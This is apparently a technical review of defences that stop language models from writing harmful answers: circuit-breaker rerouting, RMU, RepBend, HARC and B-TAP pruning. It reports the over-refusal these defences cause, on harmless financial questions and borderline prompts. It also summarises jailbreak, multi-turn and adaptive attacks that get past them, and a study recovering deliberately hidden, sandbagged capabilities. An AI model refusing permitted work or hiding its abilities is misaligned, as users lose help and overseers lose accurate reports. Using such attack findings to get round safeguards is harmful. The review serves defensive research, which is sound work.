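Rerouting needs two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that had no safety training. They removed examples that were too similar to their test requests. The retain set, also called a preservation set, contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound alarming. For Llama-3, it also contains refusals of harmful requests. Leaving those refusals out made the model harder to attack but reduced its other abilities.

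When a model already refuses well, a harmful request puts it into a refusing state, so training would disrupt that state instead of the ones that lead to harmful answers. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. The model then processes harmful text with nothing before it to trigger a refusal.

The training works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model. Make a second copy and add small trainable matrices (LoRA) to its layers up to layer 20.
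2. Run both copies on the same harmful examples and record the residual stream at layers 10 and 20.
3. Run both copies on the same examples from the retain set and record the same layers.
4. Compute a rerouting loss from the harmful examples and a retain loss from the others, and add them with weights that change during training.
5. Adjust the trainable matrices to reduce the total. Repeat for 150 steps.

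This took about 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. The frozen copy is only a reference for training, and the finished model needs no extra computation when it runs.

If h is the frozen copy's activation for a token and h′ is the trainable copy's activation for the same token, the rerouting loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h′))

A similarity of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.8, so training keeps turning the new state away from the old one. Similarities of 0 and −0.3 both give a loss of 0, because the maximum replaces any negative number with zero. Without that cut-off, training would keep pushing the similarity towards −1, where the new state points exactly opposite to the old one. It would still lie on the same line, so later layers could in principle read the same information from it with the sign reversed. A state at right angles to the old one has no component along it.

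For example, suppose the original state is (3, 0, 4). A new state of (4, 0, 3) has a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96 with it, so the loss is high. The states (4, 0, −3) and (0, 5, 0) both have a cosine of 0, so their loss is zero. The loss therefore pushes the state away from its original direction without specifying a new one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any new direction gives a low loss.

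The retain loss is the distance between the two copies' states on examples that should stay the same:

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖

Unlike the cosine, this penalises changes in a state's length as well as its direction. At step t of T, the total is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_reroute + α(t/2T) × L_retain

Zou and colleagues used α = 10 for Llama-3, so the weights on the similarity and retain terms are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. If the similarity is 0.8 and the retain distance is 0.4, the total halfway through is 7.5 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 7, and the retain term makes up a seventh of it. With the same values at the end, the total is 6 and the retain term makes up a third. Training therefore disrupts the harmful states first, then gives more weight to repairing whatever else it changed. The retain loss can have zero weight at the first step because the two copies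 are still identical.

To check that this worked, Zou and colleagues gave the original and rerouted models the opening words of a harmful answer. The two models' internal states stayed close together at layer 5 but separated sharply from layer 10 onward, even before either model had generated any text of its own.

### RMU and the random vector

An earlier method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), also disrupts internal states. Its developers designed it to make models forget hazardous knowledge. It pushes the states behind unwanted text towards a fixed random vector r:

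L_RMU = ‖h′ − αr‖

Here α is a large constant that sets the target vector's length. RMU pushes the states toward a fixed but meaningless target, and the developer has to find a suitable α by trial and error. When Zou and colleagues tried a constant random target for harmful answers, training failed to converge. Using a new random vector at each step worked, though the cosine loss was more stable.

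In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with either RMU or rerouting and tested them against eight kinds of attack. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 34.0% to 10.8% with RMU and to 8.6% with rerouting. The average score on eight tests of general ability fell from 67.1 to 54.8 with RMU, but only to 66.6 with rerouting. On Mistral-7B, RMU stopped slightly more attacks than rerouting (16.2% succeeded, compared with 19.2%), but again lowered the ability score by about 12 points. Rerouting's main advantage over RMU is therefore that it does less damage to general ability.

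### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, and averaged the results over plain requests and nine attacks, none of which had been used in training. Llama-3-8B's attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while its score on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, went from 8.05 to 8.00. For Mistral-7B, the attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% and the MT-Bench score from 7.60 to 7.53. A Mistral model trained against one particular attack did worse on both measures, with 31.7% and 6.00.

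Rerouting also worked when the model could use software tools. Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests to use a tool fell from 58% to 8%, and its score on an ordinary test of tool use rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

Over-refusal rose after rerouting. On 500 ordinary requests from real conversations, Llama's refusal rate went from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%, with Zou and colleagues counting garbled answers from the rerouted models as refusals. The increase was larger on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in form. Yousefpour and colleagues found that the published rerouted Llama complied with only 52.4% of these, compared with 92.0% for the original. A version they trained on different data complied with 89.2%, so much of this over-refusal seems to come from the choice of examples and settings.

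Another experiment in the 2024 paper limits the argument about shared states. Zou and colleagues divided the harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate model on each. The model trained only on cybercrime gave harmful answers to 4.4% of attacks about cybercrime, but to 80.1% of attacks about misinformation. For the model trained only on chemical and biological weapons, the corresponding rates were 1.6% and 73.3%. Training on a broad category of general harm worked better, with a rate of at most 20.6% in any category. If all harmful answers passed through the same states, training on any one category would have protected against the rest. A defender who uses rerouting therefore has to foresee the kinds of harm, though perhaps not the attacks themselves.

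### Where the method stands

The original test of one attack was too weak. It reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% against the two rerouted models, but *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) showed that a stronger version of the attack succeeded against both models on every request. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so it matters much more for open-weight models than for a chatbot that people can only send text to. The stronger version also succeeded every time against three models without rerouting, so the result doesn't show that rerouting is worse than other defences.

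In a broader test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used an automated attacker that adapted to the defence and achieved a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. The paper overcame 12 defences in all, including several filters, and most of them failed more than 90% of the time. Rerouting, like many other defences, had looked strong against a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues classify it as training against existing attacks, which is a little misleading because its training data is mostly harmful answers. But the result is still evidence that defenders can't ignore how attackers behave.

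Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that 54.2% of automated multi-turn attacks succeeded against the rerouted Llama-3-8B. Some loss of protection was likely, because Zou and colleagues had trained and tested only on single requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues also wanted to know what happened inside the model during these attacks.

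The researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish the rerouted model's states on harmful text from its states on harmless text, using examples with a single request and answer. It was 99.9% accurate on new examples of the same kind. They then applied it to the final answers from five conversations that had succeeded in getting the model to answer harmfully. When an answer followed the whole conversation, the classifier classified most of its tokens as harmless. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the states for the identical answer moved towards the harmful side.

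So the same harmful text can produce quite different internal states, depending on what comes before it. This is a serious problem for the claim that a harmful answer must pass through recognisable states. But the sample was only five conversations, and one of the subjects didn't fit the pattern well. The classifier was also trained only on single exchanges, so the model may represent harm in long conversations in a way the classifier couldn't detect. In that case, a circuit breaker trained on long conversations might restore some of the protection.

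*HARC* gives the claim some support. In Llama-3.1-8B, two of three kinds of jailbreak weakened the signal for harm or for refusal while the model read the prompt, but both signals were strong again while it wrote the harmful answer. The third kind produced only a moderate signal even then. The states that rerouting relies on seem to occur in many harmful answers, but an attacker can find answers where they are weak.

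The benefit of rerouting against fixed attacks depends heavily on the model. In HARC's tests of four jailbreaks, rerouting lowered the average attack success rate from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Neither model's general ability changed much. Better settings might have improved the result on Qwen, but a developer can't assume that a recipe for one model family will work on another.

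Attack success rates can also overstate how useful the answers are to an attacker. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) point out that an automatic judge gives one strong attack high scores against rerouted models, although many of the answers begin to stutter partway through and are mostly unusable.

### Broken text in place of a refusal

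The method should produce stuttering, because the cosine loss moves the model's states away from those that lead to a harmful answer without giving the model anything else to write. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the rerouted model agrees to a harmful request, writes the first word or so of a numbered list, and then produces only end-of-text markers.

Rerouting is an odd case of native refusal because the model often produces garbled text instead of declining, even though the protection comes from the weights. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, but a user whose harmless request triggers the rerouting by mistake sees what looks like a fault in the product, with no sign that rewording the question might help.

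Zou and colleagues suggested that a probe could detect when rerouting had taken effect, stop the answer and show a proper message. That would work, but it would bring back an outside component. They also suggested rerouting harmful states to a more meaningful target, such as a refusal direction or the end-of-text marker, and left this to future work.

### Rerouting towards a refusal

Yousefpour and colleagues took a step in this direction with RepBend. Their loss has four parts:

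L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β × (average similarity among states on harmful prompts) + γ × KL

The vector v_s is the change in the model's states on safe text, which the first term keeps small. The vector v_u is the change on unsafe text, which the second term makes large. The last term keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

The third term favours refusals. It rewards the model for having similar states on all harmful prompts, whether they are paired with harmful answers or refusals. The first term keeps the refusal states near their original position, because refusals count as safe text. The easiest way to make all the states similar is therefore to move the harmful ones towards the refusal ones. This effect is indirect, since the formula doesn't include a refusal direction.

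In the same eight tests on Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded an average of 3.1% of the time against RepBend and 8.6% against rerouting. In one example, the RepBend model refused to write a deceptive email, but when the researchers forced it to begin with a compliant phrase, it continued with random words, so RepBend doesn't fully replace broken text with refusals. Yousefpour and colleagues also found that RepBend is sensitive to its settings. One likely reason is that, as Simko and colleagues note, the distance that the second term rewards can grow without limit.

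Simko and colleagues identify two things that the circuit breaker loss lacks. It doesn't gather the new harmful states together, and it doesn't separate them from the new harmless ones. They use a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

L_harmful = max(0, d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

h′ is a new harmful state, h is the old state for the same text, p is the average of the new harmful states, and m is a margin. If h′ is 0.6 from p and 0.9 from h, and m is 0.5, the loss is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.2. The loss reaches zero once h′ is closer to p than to h by at least m. A corresponding loss keeps harmless states near their old positions and away from the harmful average.

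If all harmful requests lead to nearly the same state, the model can't write a detailed answer to any particular one. Simko and colleagues expect this to favour uniform replies such as refusals or warnings. But their target is only the average of the harmful states' new positions, so the uniform reply could also be nonsense. They also search for harmful states that look harmless and add them to the training examples. With both changes, attacks on Llama-3-8B's input vectors succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 29% for earlier methods of this kind.

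HARC comes closest to what Zou and colleagues proposed, because it measures a refusal direction and trains towards it. It also uses a harmfulness direction, and finds separate versions of both for the prompt and for the first 32 tokens of the answer. On a harmful example, the loss at each of the two places is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the model's states and the two directions. With an illustrative margin of 0.5, a prompt that the model registers as harmful (p_harm = 0.6) but is not about to refuse (p_ref = 0.1) has a loss of 0 + 0.4. Training then strengthens the refusal signal. On harmless examples, the loss penalises any positive component along either direction. HARC also trains the model on the text of refusals, so it learns to write a proper one, and uses a KL term to preserve its other behaviour. As training changes the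 model, the method measures the directions again every 200 steps.

The HARC tests give these averages for four jailbreaks, along with the refusal rate for harmless prompts that sound alarming:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless refused | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
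| Ordinary training on refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Representation rerouting | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC has the best balance here, and it refuses fewer harmless prompts than the original models do. The RepBend results need some caution, because RepBend probably had unsuitable settings in the tests where it refused everything. In its developers' own tests, the RepBend version of Llama-3-8B complied with 84.1% of the same kind of harmless prompts, almost as many as the original model.

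Ordinary refusal training used the same examples as HARC, so the data doesn't explain why HARC did better. But ordinary training also lacked the KL term, so the table alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from the refusal direction.

HARC also worked on larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, three of the four jailbreaks succeeded less than 1% of the time, and the success rate of the fourth fell from 68.8% to 24.2%. The fourth jailbreak produced only a moderate harm signal in the smaller model, which leaves HARC little to connect to refusal. HARC's developers did not test it against attackers who know how it works, and rerouting looked about as strong before such attackers targeted it.

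### Held back, not erased

None of these losses directly requires a model to forget the knowledge behind a harmful answer. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested whether an ability survives rerouting. They studied models trained to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers use such models as a stand-in for models that hide what they can do. On models with only the password lock, a small edit to the activations recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden accuracy without the password.

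Le and colleagues then added rerouting on top of the lock. The same edit now recovered nothing (−11%, so accuracy fell slightly), and further training recovered at most 19%. Rerouting is harder to undo than the lock because the model applies it at every token, and later layers disrupt whatever the edit has repaired. Le and colleagues describe the ability as "gated, not destroyed". With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's, and removing the trained matrices brought back the plain lock.

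The second of these results is weak evidence, because the original weights never changed and removing the additions necessarily restored the original model. The first is better, because the rerouted model itself still gave correct answers. But the training had rerouted only the states that occur without the password, and an ordinary chat model has no password that exempts its states from rerouting. For chat models, successful attacks are better evidence that the knowledge remains, because a stronger attack could not have brought back harmful answers if rerouting had erased it.

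Le and colleagues also tested a rerouted model from another research group. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the hidden accuracy when they scored only the letter of the chosen answer, but it recovered 35% when they also required coherent text. The rerouted model could often still pick the right answer without being able to write it out properly.

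## Pruning the weights that produce harmful answers

Unlike rerouting, pruning needs no training. A developer estimates which weights the harmful answers depend on, then sets those weights to zero in a single step. Researchers first used this method to study refusal, the opposite behaviour.

### The weights behind refusal

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that are necessary for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights made the models comply with nearly all the harmful test requests, while their average accuracy on six reading and reasoning tests stayed above 50%.

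The smaller model had started at 0.58. Three of the six tests offer two choices and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. A fall to 0.5 therefore removes nearly 40% of the model's margin over guessing. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, which can include garbled text. The separation was less clean than the 3% figure suggests, but refusal still seems to depend on a small share of the weights.

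Freezing those weights did not preserve refusal. After Wei and colleagues trained the smaller model further on 100 harmless examples, it complied with 94% of harmful requests when no weights were frozen and 89% when two-thirds of its weights were. They suspect that further training creates new routes around the original mechanism.

In another experiment, they removed the weights that mattered least for refusal. One kind of attack then succeeded slightly less often, though results for another kind varied. They suggested that pruning weights that are unimportant for safety, or harmful to it, might make models safer.

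Li, Su and colleagues (2026) later tested how stable such lists of weights are in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They made ten lists, each from a different set of safety examples, and measured the overlap by dividing the number of weights on all ten lists by the number on at least one. With the main score that Wei and colleagues had used, the overlap was 0.28 to 0.46, depending on the model and settings. Removing the weights that ordinary tasks need lowered it to between 0.15 and 0.26. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably find a safety region that doesn't depend on the data used.

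Their measure is strict, though. Suppose a fixed group of weights matters, and each has a 90% chance of appearing on any one list, independently of the others. Then 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of them would appear on all ten lists, and practically all would appear on at least one, so the overlap would be only 0.35 even though each list was 90% complete. By the same arithmetic, an overlap of 0.15 corresponds to lists that are about 83% complete. The result shows that the lists vary with the data, but it doesn't rule out a fixed group of important weights.

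### How B-TAP chooses weights

Orgad and colleagues looked for harmful-generation weights, the ones that support harmful answers. Their method is called Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), and works as follows:

1. Collect 412 harmful requests, with harmful answers written by a version of the same model that no longer refuses.
2. For each answer, compute the loss L = −log p(answer | request), which is low when the model considers the answer likely.
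3. Give every weight w a score, and average the scores over all the harmful examples:

   score = w × ∂L/∂w

4. Score every weight again on a preservation set of 412 harmless instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign.
5. Take the weights that most strongly support the harmful answers, strike out any that also rank high on the harmless examples, and set the rest to zero.
6. Try different cut-offs for the two rankings. Keep the pair that preserves the most accuracy on trivia questions while holding harmfulness on 100 further requests below a set limit.

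The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, so the loss should change by about −w × ∂L/∂w. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.1. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, that probability should fall to about e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90 of its earlier value.

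If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. B-TAP does not prune such weights. The score that Wei and colleagues used drops the sign, so both weights would count as equally important.

On the harmless examples, B-TAP does drop the sign of the score, because a large change in either direction could damage an ordinary ability. If the first weight has a gradient of 0.4 on these examples, its score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If that score is near the top of the harmless ranking, B-TAP keeps the weight, even though the model also uses it to produce harmful answers.

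These scores are only estimates. They are accurate for small changes and treat each weight separately, but B-TAP removes thousands of weights together, so evidence of its effect has to come from running the pruned model. The scores also worked much better when the examples were plain text than when they included the markers that chat software adds. Orgad and colleagues think the markers would have led the method to weights that process markers.

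B-TAP removed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000005 = 40,000

at the low end and

8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000

at the high end. By comparison, 3% of a model with 7 billion weights is 210 million.

The list of candidates was longer than the list of weights finally pruned. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chosen cut-off gave about 320,000 candidates, the top 0.004% of weights. It seems that most were dropped because they also ranked high for harmless answers, which suggests that harmful answers depend largely on weights that ordinary answers also need.

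### How far harmful answers declined

The main experiments used the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. For most tests, Orgad and colleagues used new requests in five categories (malware, physical harm, hate speech, privacy violation and adult content). They graded the answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier that gives 0 to a refusal or a harmless answer and 1 to a fully compliant, specific and relevant one. Garbled text also gets a low score.

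The average scores before and after pruning were:

| Type of attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded requests | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Text optimised by computer | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Translation with role play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Very long prompts | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

A dash means that the attack did not work on the original model, so there was little for pruning to prevent.

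Pruning is least effective against the long prompts used on Llama. The table gives the result for the longest version, but with a much shorter version, the pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the original 0.218, so pruning gave no protection.

The hardest test disabled the models' refusals and added a second attack. The original Llama scored 0.67 and the pruned one 0.35, so the pruned model kept about half of its measured ability to write harmful answers. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruning worked much better on requests from the collection that supplied the pruning examples, where it made the same attacks 82% to 95% less harmful and lowered trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points. However, Orgad and colleagues picked the best cut-offs for those requests after seeing the results, which makes the method look better, and the selected weights may also be partly specific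 to the style of that collection.

General ability fell a little. On the same six tests Wei and colleagues used, Llama's average fell from 0.63 to 0.58 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 0.66 to 0.62. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by four points in both models. Across a wider set of benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, the largest loss was in following instructions. The pruned models also became more cautious about some harmless subjects, such as financial advice.

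### Checking that the choice of weights matters

To check whether removing any 80,000 weights would disturb the model enough to spoil its harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues removed random weights, matching the number in each matrix and their approximate sizes. Over three random draws, neither the harmfulness scores nor the benchmark results changed noticeably. Most individual weights in a large model matter very little, so this result is expected if the pruning score identifies unusual ones.

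The researchers also tried keeping the top-ranked weights and removing the next group. This reduced harmful answers too, but by less, especially in the Qwen models and under the strongest attacks. In Llama it also damaged instruction following more. So the ranking is informative, but no clear cutoff separates harmful-generation weights from the rest.

In a third check, B-TAP could not remove factual knowledge without damaging other abilities. The method therefore does not work as cleanly on every target as it did on harm.

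Pruning also affected useful behavior in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to defer to a user's false beliefs. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used B-TAP to set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two models. The models deferred less to mistaken users, and their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. But they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, including corrections that would have fixed a wrong answer.

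The preservation set contained ordinary factual questions and general instructions, but no examples of a model accepting a correction. When Shapira and colleagues selected weights again, using only cases in which models followed a reliable source, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new random samples gave an overlap of 70–85%. Two runs of B-TAP on the same behaviour therefore mostly agree, which bears on the doubts that Li and colleagues raise. The results also mean that good benchmark scores can't rule out the loss of a closely related ability that nobody thought to include in the preservation set.

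### One group of weights for several harms

If each kind of harm had its own weights, a developer would need examples of every kind to find the weights to prune. Orgad and colleagues tested for this separation by pruning weights selected with examples from one category and measuring harmful answers in another. They first removed requests that belonged to both. For example, if they selected weights using malware requests and tested on privacy, they would exclude a request for malware that steals personal data.

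Pruning weights selected from malware answers also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Nearly every pairing of categories gave a similar result. The models' refusals were disabled in these tests, so the effect wasn't simply a general increase in refusing. The weights selected for different harms also overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with those selected for answering trivia questions.

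Rerouting transferred much less well. When Zou and colleagues trained a model only on cybercrime, most attacks about misinformation still worked. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the pruning test didn't include misinformation among its five categories, and the attacks and measures differed. Perhaps B-TAP finds something that many harmful answers share, while rerouting learns states more specific to a subject. But a misinformation article can look much like an ordinary news article, and may depend less on the shared weights.

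The overlap between the weights that produce harmful answers and those that support ordinary ability varies with model size. In the Qwen family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate the two at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but with a significant loss of ability, and the separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. They warn that larger models may also use more of the same weights for different kinds of harm, so an adjustment aimed at one kind is more likely to affect the others.

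### Separability through training

These weights might be separable in any language model, or safety training might make them separable. OLMo-3 helps distinguish these possibilities because its developers released copies from successive stages of training. Orgad and colleagues pruned six copies of the 7-billion-parameter version at many strengths. For each copy, they recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

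| Stage just completed | Reduction when the model can still refuse | Reduction with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First general training | 47.1% | – |
| Further general training | 54.7% | – |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | – |
| Training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Training on example answers taught the model to refuse, and pruning then made it refuse more. With refusals disabled, over half of the reduction in harmful answers from pruning disappeared, so pruning had worked mostly by strengthening refusals. The next training stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After this stage, pruning greatly reduced harmful answers even when the model could not refuse.

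A ten-point loss is large for this model, which answered only about 44% of the trivia questions correctly before pruning. With the loss limited to five points and refusals disabled, the reductions for the last three stages are 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%. The reduction still jumps after preference training, but the final stage no longer looks like an improvement.

Orgad and colleagues call this concentration of harmful generation into fewer, more separable weights "mechanistic compression". Other models mostly fit the pattern. With refusals disabled and a limit of ten points, pruning reduced harmful answers by 97.0% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 39.7% in a Mistral chat model that had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. The Qwen models fit less clearly, because harmful answers were already easy to reduce before chat training. But those early versions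 also refused 40–48% of the time, so their general training data probably included examples of refusal.

These comparisons do not isolate the cause. Preference training comes after training on example answers, so the later OLMo copies have had more training of every kind, and Llama and Mistral differ in far more than their safety training. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a controlled experiment to identify the cause. If their explanation is right, pruning works much better in addition to safety training than on its own.

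### Refusals, broken text and knowledge of harm

Pruned models that can still refuse harmful requests usually do so. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate for direct harmful requests from 85% to 99%, and pruned models often returned to refusing even after an attack had made them begin a harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues think some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal. B-TAP therefore strengthens the model's own refusal as well as impairing its harmful answers.

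When a pruned model can't refuse, its answers to harmful requests are often garbled. In one example the model repeats a single letter, and in another it repeats a sentence about not giving such advice. Rerouted models produce similar text.

Pruning leaves the knowledge behind harmful answers largely intact. Orgad and colleagues asked two pruned models whether requests were harmful and why. The models tended to refuse these questions too, so the researchers bypassed the refusals to measure the underlying ability. The last row of the table shows the results without the bypass.

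| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Requests for an explanation refused | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |

After pruning, both models almost stopped producing harmful answers but could still explain harm fairly well. Orgad and colleagues overstate how well Llama could still recognize harm, which they describe as nearly intact. The pruned Llama called almost a third of harmless requests harmful, and a model that calls more requests harmful will also catch more of the harmful ones.

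The split could help a company that wants a model to moderate content or explain dangers without being able to write the dangerous material. B-TAP doesn't yet produce such a model. In ordinary use, the pruned Qwen model refused 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful, so a moderator would get little use from the knowledge the model had kept.

The weights for writing, refusing, recognising and explaining were largely different. The overlap between any two lists, measured as the number of shared weights divided by the number on either list, was below 0.033. But these abilities can still depend on each other. When the researchers pruned Llama's weights for explaining harm, its harmful answers also became incoherent. They found no way to remove its ability to recognise harm without damaging the whole model.

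Harmful generation is also spread across more of the network than refusal, which depended on a few neighbouring layers. In the Qwen models, pruning the selected weights in any continuous half of the layers had less effect than pruning them in every layer. In Llama, pruning one particular half was enough, but pruning any one quarter was not. The selected weights are few but scattered across layers, so B-TAP probably does more than disable a single step in the computation.

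### Necessary but not sufficient

B-TAP supports the conclusion that harmful answers depend on the selected weights, but not on those weights alone. Without them, a model writes far fewer usable harmful answers. But when Orgad and colleagues kept only those weights and set all the others to zero, the model collapsed. Writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, factual knowledge and everything else that goes into an ordinary answer.

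The pruned Llama still scored 0.35 in the hardest test, so the removed weights aren't necessary for every harmful answer. Further training on harmful examples also restored part of the model's ability to give such answers, which shows that a model can learn another way to produce them.

Orgad and colleagues present B-TAP mainly as a way to learn how models are organised. They call the results a proof of concept, and say they chose the settings to show that harmful generation is separable rather than to minimise it. The experiments give developers a reason to look for defences that act on these weights, but the pruned models are not a finished defence.

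### Emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues also applied B-TAP to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice suggested illegal street racing to a bored user.

The researchers used three sets of bad advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each set, they trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 further prompts. They used those answers to score the weights, pruned the original model, and then trained the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. It learned to give the narrow bad advice as well as an unpruned model did, but misbehaved less than the unpruned model on other subjects. Removing random weights did not reduce this misbehavior.

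In most cases, pruning weights selected with one kind of bad advice also reduced broad misbehaviour in models trained on another kind. Pruning weights selected for harmful answers reduced it only occasionally, so the two problems seem to have mostly separate causes inside the model. Pruning sometimes damaged other abilities. For example, pruning with the extreme-sports data made Qwen2.5-14B significantly worse at programming. The test of broad misbehaviour used only eight open-ended questions, in two formats, so it covers a small part of what a misaligned model might do.

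## Damage to other capabilities and how it is limited

Pruning only slightly lowered models' scores on standard benchmarks, but it made them respond more cautiously to harmless questions about money. Steering, stored edits and rerouting also had side effects, mostly over-refusal and poorer instruction following. How much a developer can reduce this damage depends on its cause.

### Why an edit changes more than its target

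Most weights and neurons contribute to several abilities, so changing them for one purpose affects the others. After Orgad and colleagues pruned a Qwen model's refusal weights, the model still wrote fluent explanations of why requests were harmful, but some made no sense. In one, it objected to a request about software piracy on the grounds that the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. The weights selected for refusing hardly overlapped with those selected for explaining, so a small overlap can't rule out this kind of damage.

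A measured direction can also mix harm with topic or style. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for harm and one for programming. If the harmful examples average (4, 3) and the harmless ones average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 2), which includes programming only because the harmful examples contained more of it. A harmful request unrelated to programming, at (4, 0), scores 4 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 12 along this direction. A harmless programming question, at (0, 6), also scores 0 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 12, so an edit that uses the direction treats the two alike. If the harmless examples contained as much programming as the harmful ones, their average might be (1, 3), the difference would be (3, 0), and the programming question would score 0.

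Some knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses. For example, a poisoner and a doctor can both use knowledge of how a toxin acts on the body. Removing that knowledge from the model would take it away from the doctor too, even if the method found exactly the weights that hold it, so someone has to decide whether the protection is worth the loss. Better localisation does help when the damage comes from shared weights or mixed directions, because a developer can look for a more specific set of weights or a cleaner direction.

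### Harmless questions about money

Orgad and colleagues tested for spillover using financial advice, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those for insider-trading strategies, and to answer the rest. They generated harmless financial questions and asked each model these questions before and after pruning it with B-TAP.

| Model | Long answers | Apologies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
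| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0% → 73.0% | 0% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0% → 45.9% | 0% → 0.5% |

The pruned Llama became nearly useless for these questions. The Qwen models often apologised and then answered anyway, which is irritating but much less serious. Orgad and colleagues think the pruned weights are closely tied to subjects that the model has learned to refuse, so removing them also worsens its answers to harmless questions on those subjects. The preservation set may also have contributed. It came from a general collection of instructions from which other researchers had already removed safety-related prompts, so it probably contained few borderline questions.

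B-TAP was much less selective when it targeted factual knowledge. The researchers selected weights that supported the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions, pruned them at many strengths, and measured both trivia accuracy and the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests. Accuracy and harmfulness fell roughly in proportion in all three models. When B-TAP targeted harmful answers, harmfulness fell steeply while accuracy changed little.

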